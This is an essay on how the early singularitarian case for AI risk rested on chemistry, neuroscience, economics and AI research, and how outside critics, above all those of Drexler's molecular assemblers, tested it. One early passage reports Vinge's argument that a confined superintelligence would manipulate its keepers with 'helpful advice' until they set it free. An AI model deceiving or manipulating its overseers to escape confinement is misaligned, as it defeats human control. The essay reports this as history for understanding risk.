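# How outside scientists' criticism changed the early arguments about AI risk

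## What did the early singularitarians claim, and which sciences did their claims depend on?

Between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, a small group of futurists argued that artificial intelligence would soon become able to improve itself, surpass humans, and then transform the world or destroy it. They called this turning point the Singularity. Their case drew on chemistry, neuroscience, economics and AI research, and specialists in all four fields disputed parts of it. Many current arguments about the dangers of AI descend from that case, so it matters which objections changed it, which ones its defenders answered or ignored, and which ones later events settled.

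The people who worked towards the Singularity called themselves singularitarians. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and who works to that end, which excluded people who merely expected it to happen. A mailing list for singularitarians opened in April 1999; its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), stated that every subscription needed approval. In July 2000 the movement gained a non-profit organisation, the Singularity Institute, which centred on Yudkowsky and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

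### Good, Vinge and Drexler

The oldest part of the case comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen before the end of the twentieth century.

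He thought designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and that faster computers alone would not be enough. He offered a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how assemblies of neurons work. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has proved much more accurate than the date he predicted.

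Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the word "Singularity" for this event. He noted that John von Neumann had already used it to describe accelerating technology. Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady growth of computing power.

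Vinge acknowledged how much this depended on the brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that put computers ten to forty years away from the raw power of a brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume. If so, the machines of the day might fall short by ten orders of magnitude, and Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never come. He remained confident later. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and judged that hardware was still on Moravec's track. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts based on comparing hardware with the brain.

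Vinge saw more danger than Good did. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought docility unlikely and human extinction possible. He rejected two safeguards, confinement and strict built-in rules. A confined machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Strict rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour dangerous machines without such rules.

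Eric Drexler, an American engineer, disagreed with Vinge about confinement. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described molecular assemblers, machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in place so that they bond where intended. Assemblers able to copy themselves could make manufacturing extremely cheap. They could also produce weapons in vast numbers, or run out of control and consume the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. That same year, Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, who had been aware of the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, wrote that he aspired to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI".

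Many of these people knew one another through the Extropians, an online group of the 1990s. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* describes the members as techno-optimist libertarians and transhumanists (people who hope to take humanity beyond its biological limits). It lists Yudkowsky, Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among the prominent members.

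### Three schools under one name

By the 2000s, "the Singularity" referred to several incompatible theories. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, Yudkowsky separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
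| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict what a superhuman one will do, so nobody can foresee that future | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve on human intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence, before physical limits stop it | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

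The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is making a prediction about a world of superhuman minds, and the event-horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace once those minds take over research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

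Yudkowsky explained his own school's strong claim by comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements, of similar size, that each improvement to an AI makes possible. If *k* is below 1, the improvements eventually stop. Counting the first, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky held that *k* exceeds 1, but his essay contains no measurement of it.

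These distinctions make it harder to judge the critics. An economist who shows that exponential trends tend to flatten has weakened the case made by Kurzweil's school, but Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an intelligence explosion does not need a smooth curve. However, people also borrowed premises from other schools. Vinge, the only named advocate of unpredictability, took his dates from the hardware curve. Replying "that is not our theory" therefore answers an objection only if the person replying has not used the disputed premise elsewhere.

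### Outracing nanotechnology

Around 2000, the singularitarians' main reason for hurrying to build AI was the danger of nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised until 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) named AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted to "outrace nanotechnology" by building a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it surpasses humans. His target was 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better.

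He reached these dates by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and the other technologies didn't interfere. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, then interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for recent breakthroughs and investment. He concluded that nanotechnology had even odds of arriving by about 2010. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Because he expected nanotechnology to arrive first, he thought someone had to speed up AI, and he believed that extra effort would advance software more readily than the machinery needed for uploading.

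He considered the military use of nanotechnology far more likely, and far deadlier, than an accidental outbreak of grey goo. He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons, which helped prevent the Cold War from becoming open war. But he admitted that he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each one. This is a serious gap because the deadline for his entire plan depended on that information. As insurance, he proposed survival stations in space and a "brute-force" seed AI that programmers would design in advance and run as soon as nanotechnology supplied powerful enough computers.

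Academic AI had little part in the plan. Yudkowsky thought that ideologies left over from the 1950s had crippled the field, and he was unsure whether telling AI researchers about the project would be worth the controversy. He considered Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the only program that had ever amounted to an attempt at a whole mind. This reassured him, because it meant there was no long history of failure to explain.

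Yudkowsky gave his bleakest estimates in a March 1999 message to the Extropians list, which another member, den Otter (1999), quoted in order to dispute it. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He expected nanotechnological war before 2015, and in 2003 at the earliest. He thought seed AI would most realistically succeed in 2020, or in 2006 if his own project, Elisson, went as well as he could hope. On his central estimates, the war would come at least five years before the AI that might prevent it.

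Yudkowsky acknowledged that the AI might not be safe. A day later Brown (1999), another list member, quoted him as calling humanity's treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He wanted to take the risk anyway, because he judged a good outcome this way ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes together. Uploading a human first, which might sound safer, needed advanced nanotechnology and so would come after the weapons. But Yudkowsky wrote in January 2000 that an AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer.

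Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers of nanotechnology and superintelligence in the wrong order. Nanotechnology, he wrote, was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a superintelligence would have everyone at its mercy. By July he was calling the AI plan reckless to the point of suicide. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he himself had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the Singularity down. Den Otter was a fellow Extropian, not an outside scientist, but he had plainly stated the later case against haste, with no visible effect that year.

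Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) set out a more careful version of the race. He defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Accidental grey goo came sixth because engineers could do a good deal to prevent it.

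Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early because it would speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the period in which destructive replicators exist without adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make a later superintelligence safe. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, so he thought it better to face them first. He allowed one main exception, which was that nanotechnology would help if it mattered to reach superintelligence through uploading. His argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since it doesn't depend on a date for either technology. It still depends on assemblers being possible, and it treats the danger from AI as fixed, when delay might give people time to reduce it.

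### From speeding AI up to warning about it

Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want. When he revised the *Principles* in 2001, he recalled once being sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, though in his 1999 messages he was already giving even odds. In both cases, he treated a superintelligence's ethics as something to discover rather than design.

According to the summaries of his autobiographical posts in *Rationality Reading Group*, Yudkowsky first took up "Friendly AI", the project of designing an AI whose goals stay good for humans, as a contingency plan, and recognised his mistakes only once he thought of intelligence as an optimization process. Such a process steers the world towards some target, and greater skill at steering doesn't imply that the target is good. By December 2004 he was describing his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence"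 of superintelligences as an error, one he would have made even if nobody on the Extropians list had pestered him about the subject (Yudkowsky 2004). He later told the story in a sequence of posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, which includes "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". These accounts all rely on his memory of his own thinking, and people seldom keep good records of who persuaded them.

The practical conclusion was reversed, though most of the argument stayed the same. If a superintelligence will do harm unless someone has built it with the right goals, then being the first to build one doesn't help if the design is wrong. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the event it had originally set out to bring about.

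### Four premises and the sciences behind them

For years, nobody at the Institute set out the revised argument in one place. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with the Institute, complained that anyone who wanted a clear version had to construct it, and he did so in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). His version was roughly that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design will probably go through a fast "takeoff" from human level to superintelligence, and will probably end up with values that leave no room for people. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. Adding what the older, nanotechnological version required brings the total to four premises.

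*Assemblers are feasible.* This claim depends on chemistry and physics. It requires that a machine can position reactive molecules accurately enough and that the molecules will then bond as intended. Yudkowsky's deadline and the first danger on Bostrom's list both relied on it, but well-known chemists and physicists said that such machines could not work. If they were right, the original reason for haste no longer holds, though a hostile superintelligence would still be as dangerous as its other means allowed.

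*The brain's computing power indicates how much computing AI will need.* This premise depends on neuroscience to estimate how much computing a brain does, and on computer engineering to predict when machines will match it. An error in either would mainly change the predicted date of the singularity, though Vinge saw that a large enough error could mean the singularity was unattainable. Yudkowsky relied on this premise less than others did. He wrote in the *Plan* that a mind would take a tremendous amount of original design, and that a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware would not produce one. He considered the evidence from AI research more pressing.

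*Self-improvement has strong returns.* Good passed over this step quickly. A machine better than any human at designing machines will produce a better machine, but his definition doesn't settle how much better it will be or how long the next round will take. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the machine's growing intelligence may only offset the growing difficulty. AI researchers have evidence on this from their own programs, and economists have evidence from studying how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. Hanson, an economist inside the community, became its most persistent doubter on this point. Without strong returns, people would have time to notice a badly designed AI and correct it.

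*Capable AI will not be benign by default.* This premise depends on evolutionary biology and psychology, which try to explain where human kindness and the human appetite for power come from, and on decision theory, which studies what an agent with given goals would do. It also depends on moral philosophy, because Yudkowsky's early optimism assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. This premise affects what to do more than any other, because someone who accepts the rest but denies this one should build AI as fast as possible, as Yudkowsky wanted to in 1999.

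### What could become of an objection

Outside critics were people with research expertise in one of these sciences who did not belong to the singularitarian community when they criticised it. Goertzel is a borderline case because of his ties to the Institute. A critic's objection could have one of four outcomes, which a made-up dispute will illustrate. A futurist predicts that battery-powered airliners will carry passengers across the Atlantic by 2020, and an electrochemist objects that batteries store too little energy for their weight.

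Proponents *absorbed* an objection if they changed their claim to address the problem it raised, as the futurist would by now predicting electric flights of two hundred kilometres. They *rebutted* it if they answered its substance, as the futurist would by producing measurements of a new battery that stores enough energy. They *ignored* it if they did not answer its substance, even if they discussed it at length. A futurist who replies that experts once laughed at the Wright brothers has ignored the electrochemist, because the remark has no bearing on batteries. Events have *overtaken* an objection if they settled the matter regardless of what either side had argued, as when 2020 passes and no such airliner has flown.

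One objection can have several of these outcomes in turn, and events can settle a dispute in favour of either side. Absorption is the hardest to establish, because the new prediction reads the same whether the futurist switched to short flights in response to the electrochemist or at an investor's request.

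## Were the chemists and physicists right that molecular assemblers could not work?

Richard Smalley, the most prominent critic of Drexler's assemblers, said they would never exist. He was wrong about the step he criticized most, because experimenters can now push a pair of carbon atoms into place on a surface so that it stays bonded there. But nobody has built anything close to an assembler. Two physicists, Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, gave more detailed reasons to doubt that anyone would build one soon, and most of those reasons still hold.

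### From one bond to a factory

In ordinary synthesis, chemists mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine controls where the molecules meet. A tool carries a reactive group of atoms at its tip, and a positioning device presses the tip against one site on the workpiece until the group bonds there. When the device pulls the tool away, the group stays on the workpiece if its bond to the tool breaks first. The machine can then repeat the cycle at the next site with a fresh or recharged tool.

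Drexler outlined the rest of the proposal, which is factory engineering, in letters to Smalley that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Conveyors would carry small parts to larger positioning devices, which would join them into bigger parts and finally into products large enough to handle, including more factories. Drexler had at first imagined swarms of microscopic assemblers. By the time of his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he had replaced them with a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. Smalley can't have caused that change, because Drexler made it nine years before Smalley's best-known attack.

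Drexler expected such factories to be fast, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. He estimated that single chemical steps could happen millions of times per second. Even so, one device adding a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to place the roughly 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. Making useful amounts of material therefore requires an enormous number of devices working at once, and Drexler proposed to get them by having factories build more factories.

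Drexler also claimed in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Jones's *The future of nanotechnology*, in Physics World, summarises the part of his argument that came from biology. Ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, already assemble their products one amino acid at a time. They do so with soft, unpromising materials and designs produced by undirected evolution, so Drexler argued that engineers with better materials ought to do much better.

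Smalley and Drexler often argued about four claims at once: that a machine could place one group of atoms correctly, that it could place a million, that the method would work for most materials, and that a machine built this way could copy itself. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt any of the others.

### Smalley's fingers

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. He began as an admirer of *Engines of Creation*, which had started him on nanotechnology when he read it in 1991, and in 1997 he gave the keynote talk at a Foresight Institute conference. Afterwards he described two problems with molecular assemblers in an interview published as Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. The first was that a reaction typically involves 10 or 20 neighbouring atoms, each free to move in three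 directions, so a builder has to control as many as 60 motions. The second was that a robot's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. But with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger, he said, "I think you can do it".

Four years later, Smalley opened his Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), by asking how soon Drexler's robots would appear, and answered "never". He argued that a reaction happens in a region only about a nanometre across, where the electrons binding each atom respond to the exact positions of all its neighbours. A robot would therefore need a separate arm for each of those atoms, and there isn't room. The atom it was moving would also stick to the arm. Hal Finney, a programmer who posted extracts to the Extropians list that August, said that people who already knew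 Smalley's criticisms would find nothing really new in the article.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'", any more than enzymes and ribosomes do. He proposed to position whole molecules. Each atom in a molecule stays bonded to its neighbours while the molecule reacts, so nothing else has to hold it. If one approach gives the wrong product, the designer picks different reactants, positions or surrounding groups, or a different target.

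Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what an assembler could build. Enzymes work in water, he said, so an assembler that used them could not build anything unstable in water, or make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He added that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. He said that chemical groups fixed beside the reactive site would take the place of a solvent and catalyst, and that mechanical control would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

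In his last letter, Smalley no longer denied that pushing molecules together produces a reaction, but he said it would usually be the wrong one. Two molecules pressed together can rearrange in many ways, and he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

That last objection was much better than the one about fingers. In the finger argument, Smalley had assumed that controlling a reaction means gripping every atom in it, which neither chemists nor enzymes do. Moriarty, a critic of Drexler, later said in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. Drexler had therefore rebutted the finger argument by 2003.

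Drexler did not show that the list was long. He cited *Nanosystems*, general theory about reaction rates and the variety of things chemists can already make in solution. The only specific mechanosynthetic reaction in the printed exchange appears in a picture caption, which describes a tool that inserts a carbon-bearing group into a strained bond, twists by 90 degrees and pulls free. Neither man discussed it in the letters. Smalley never explained why the surroundings that steer a reaction have to float in a liquid rather than be built into a solid tool, and he offered no calculation for any reaction. His favourite comparison was that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. A software developer who signed himself Eric K. complained on Jones's blog that this gave him no idea where to look for errors in the published simulations.

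### Jones on heat, friction and surfaces

In late 2005 Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, listed the weak points of molecular nanotechnology in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. For each one, he described research that might resolve it. He told a reader to treat the list as a referee's report on an imaginary $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies and ask them to come back in two years.

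He first asked whether the machine parts would keep their shape. Their designers had drawn small gears and bearings in software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. But atoms at a real surface lack neighbours on one side and tend to shift into a new arrangement, which physicists call reconstruction. Some tiny diamond particles, for example, form an outer layer of carbon resembling graphite. A part could still work in an unstable shape if the energy barrier to rearrangement were high enough, but someone would have to calculate that barrier for each part.

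Heat makes everything at this scale shake. If a part sits in a mounting of stiffness *s*, its typical displacement in any one direction is √(*k*ᴮ*T*/*s*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Jones agreed that Drexler had done such calculations correctly and had shown that a positioning arm could hold its tip to within an atom's width. But he doubted that this was enough, because Drexler had applied the calculation to a single arm, and in a complete machine every support and mounting would shake too.

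A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* objected that scanning microscopes have positioned tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that heat doesn't prevent precise positioning, but weaker evidence about Drexler's machines, because a laboratory microscope holds its tip with a large, rigid apparatus, while an assembler would have to hold its tip with parts a few nanometres across.

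Jones worried about friction because small machines have a lot of surface area for their volume. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with other researchers' detailed simulations. Friction turns motion into heat, which makes parts more likely to rearrange. Drexler's design for an electric motor was ingenious but only an outline, and it needed extremely precise gaps between parts that would be shaking.

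Getting materials in and out was another problem. The machinery would need an almost perfect vacuum, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with an exposed part and ruin it, but it would also have to take in raw materials. Living cells have pumps that can distinguish calcium from sodium, but they are flexible and let some of the wrong ions through. Jones wanted to see a rigid valve, designed atom by atom, that admitted one kind of molecule and completely excluded water and oxygen.

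In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Jones (2008) argued that medical nanorobots would be "more bio than bot". According to the Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, the magazine's contents page carried the stronger claim that such robots "violate the laws of physics", which did not appear in the subtitle of Jones's article.

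Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the two theorists who had done most to develop Drexler's scheme, replied to the magazine in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008). They called Jones's points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that gears would run inside sealed housings. Most diamond particles keep their structure if hydrogen or something similar caps the surface. Experiments had shown that friction nearly vanishes between rigid crystals whose atoms don't line up. They added that nobody had yet funded intense research on such machinery, so its absence proved little.

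Jones went through the reply point by point in 2009, in Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*. He argued that a sealed housing works for a computer chip because only electrical signals have to cross it, but a medical robot has to exchange molecules with the body. The very low friction depends on rigidity, and such small pieces of diamond would be rather floppy at room temperature. Quantum simulations had shown capped diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across spontaneously rearranging their surfaces. But he conceded that none of his objections proved physical impossibility.

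Freitas and Merkle responded to the substance of most of Jones's criticisms, but on the valve and on friction in a complete machine they offered expectations when he had asked for designs and simulations. His objections on those two points are still open. Jones has been right so far about the direction of research. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who read *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was persuaded by it, wrote in his notebook entry *Nanotechnology* in July 2026 that molecular technology had kept improving along wet, chemical lines, even in the work of people Drexler had inspired.

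### Moriarty and the missing reactions

Moriarty based his criticism on experimental work. His group at the University of Nottingham had spent about a decade moving single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, which use a very sharp tip to probe or image a surface. In 2004 Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted Drexler's ideas, asked Moriarty to expand on some sceptical remarks. Moriarty answered with an eight-page letter, which Jones introduced in the Soft Machines post *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*. In January 2005 Jones released the whole correspondence, by then 56 pages long, in a sequel to that post.

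Much of the exchange between Moriarty and Phoenix concerned Freitas's plan for making the first tool. A tool molecule is far too small for a microscope to grip, so Freitas proposed growing a diamond handle around it from carbon-bearing gas, in the shape of an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty pointed out that the physics of crystal growth determines a crystal's shape, and that nobody had grown such a pyramid from a single molecule. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting them bond. Moriarty then quoted Freitas's own judgment that this method produced an inferior tool, with the position, orientation and number of attached molecules "poorly controlled". That is a serious defect for chemistry that depends on placing atoms exactly.

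A limited version of the fat-fingers problem also reappeared. One reaction in *Nanosystems* requires two tools to reach the same spot from perpendicular directions. Moriarty argued that even a tip rounded to a radius of one nanometre, far sharper than most, would be too blunt to leave room for the other tool. A participant in the discussion answered that it was unfair to judge Drexler's drawing of a mature technology by the tips of 2005. The participant was right that blunt tips don't prove the reaction impossible, but Drexler's drawing doesn't show how to make a sharper one.

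Moriarty's most important objection was to generalizing from one material to all materials. Drexler had told him that if one reaction failed, designers would choose another. Moriarty accepted that they could, but each discarded reaction leaves fewer to choose from, and a chemist can learn little about making aluminium oxide from a recipe for diamond. When Moriarty attacked the idea of a "universal assembler", Drexler called it a straw man and a distortion of what he had proposed in 1986. Moriarty replied by quoting *Engines of Creation*, which uses the phrase as a heading and promises below it that assemblers would use almost any reactive molecule known to chemistry. Drexler had narrowed his claim without admitting that he had once made the broader one.

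Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, credited Drexler with an inspiring and valid core idea, computer-controlled chemistry on single molecules. He thought *Nanosystems* described the upper levels of the machine in detail but left out the lowest, the specific reactions for a specific material. Nobody had yet performed even the simplest operation in the book, mechanically pulling one hydrogen atom off a surface.

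In his letters to Smalley, Drexler had twice called for an independent scientific review. A committee of the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of federal nanotechnology research. The committee concluded that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve. It did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding investigators who could produce experiments linked to the theory. This position was close to Moriarty's and supported neither Smalley's "never" nor any timetable.

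### Two carbon atoms on diamond

The reaction that theorists studied most closely was a single step, placing a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, on a diamond surface. Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators designed a tool for this step, a small cage of carbon atoms resembling a fragment of diamond, with germanium replacing two of the corner atoms. The dimer sat across those two corners, and the designers hoped that germanium would release it more easily than carbon would.

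titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through their simulation. Lowering the tool is easy. Once the dimer has bonded to the diamond as well as to the tool, the energy of the whole arrangement is about 3 electronvolts lower than before, so the atoms settle into it readily. Raising the tool and leaving the dimer behind means climbing a barrier of about 5 electronvolts. That is roughly 200 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so heat will not do it, but a firm mechanical pull can.

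Pulling the tool away can break either the dimer's bonds to the tool or its bonds to the diamond. The theorists calculated that breaking the bonds to the diamond takes about 1 electronvolt less energy, which favours tearing the dimer off over leaving it in place. When they simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to deposit the dimer four times out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. This is a more precise form of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if their dimers met, and that a tool could strip hydrogen from its neighbour and spoil itself, so a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

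A later paper called this analysis too simple and reported that, in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool deposited its dimer every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but did not feel qualified to rule it out. The two results can't both be right about the same tool, and only an experiment could show which is. Moriarty had already commented in 2005 that a 20% success rate in a simulation "does not bode well for an experiment".

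Moriarty then tried to do the experiment himself. He and Freitas had agreed in 2005 to continue their discussions as collaborators, although Moriarty insisted that he was not endorsing molecular manufacturing and that the debate had made him a firmer critic. His funded project began in 2008. His team was the only experimental one in the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle had formed to build an assembler. The Collaboration hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

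The Nottingham team never got as far as the dimer. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months on diamond they had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. Without seeing the atoms, an experimenter can't tell whether a reaction has worked. A microscope tip often loses its sharp end. On silicon, an experimenter can restore it by pushing it gently into the sample, which recoats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the damaged tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, while silicon forms wide, flat terraces after heating to about 1,200 °C.

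So the team switched to silicon and used the force of a tip to flip surface atoms between two positions. This controlled chemical bonds mechanically but added nothing to the surface. Years of calculations on diamond tools had not predicted that the first obstacle would be getting a clear image. By 2023 titotal judged the diamond research "fairly dead", but thought a new technique might revive it.

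### Carbon on silicon, 2026

The new technique came from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle were among its researchers. In May, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed carbon pairs at chosen sites on silicon, the material that had worked for Moriarty.

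A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. The CBN team inverted this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over a surface scattered with tall molecules, each of which served as both tip and tool. Each molecule stands on three legs and has a carbon cage containing one germanium atom, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. This design avoids much of the difficulty with tips that Moriarty had described, because chemists synthesise the tool's working end and know its structure in advance. Once a molecule has lost its carbon pair, the team moves to an unused one.

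The team carried out each transfer at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. A coat of hydrogen initially kept the silicon chip unreactive. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, exposing two reactive silicon atoms, and a higher voltage to knock the iodine off the tool. They then set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction, and brought the chip and the molecule together. On each attempt they went 50 picometres closer, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and then took an image. They repeated this until the image changed, which meant that the carbon had moved to the chip.

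They could also add a second pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain attached to the silicon. The table gives the results for a sequence of four transfers that ends with two such chains side by side.

| Transfer | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair on bare silicon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
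| A pair added to one of them, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| A pair added to the other, making two chains | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In a separate demonstration, the team arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The researchers identified what they had built by comparing their images with simulated ones and ruling out other structures.

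These results settle the dispute over whether mechanical positioning can make a chosen bond at a chosen place. In 2003 Smalley had questioned whether enzyme-like chemistry was possible "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum", and for this reaction it is. The fingers did not stick, either. The tool released its cargo more than nine times out of ten, even though calculations on similar molecules put its bond to the carbon at 5.200 electronvolts, slightly stronger than the silicon's at 5.139. The same company had already used its molecular tools to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon, the basic operation that Moriarty had said in 2005 was still undone. In the conference abstract *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication…*, Blue, Ahmed and colleagues also reported adding and removing individual silicon atoms.

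Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told the Extropians' present-day mailing list that he thought the paper proved the sceptics wrong. The paper does defeat the finger argument, but Smalley's point that few reactions would work still stands, because the team has shown only a few reactions on one material. Smalley was also right that a reaction needs more than a push, although he was wrong about what else it needs. On silicon without the hydrogen coat, the same carbon pairs had ended up in many different arrangements, and Cowie and colleagues concluded that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool.

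The yields are excellent for an experiment but far too low for a factory. Multiplying the four rates in the table gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. At the average rate of 93%, fewer than one run in a thousand would get through a hundred transfers. To have even odds of completing a million transfers without error, a machine could fail only about once in 1.4 million. Drexler had promised the reliability of digital switching. The team can see its mistakes because it images the site after each attempt, and it may learn to repair some of them because its tools can also remove atoms. But imaging after every step is slow, and Drexler's output figures assumed a million steps a second.

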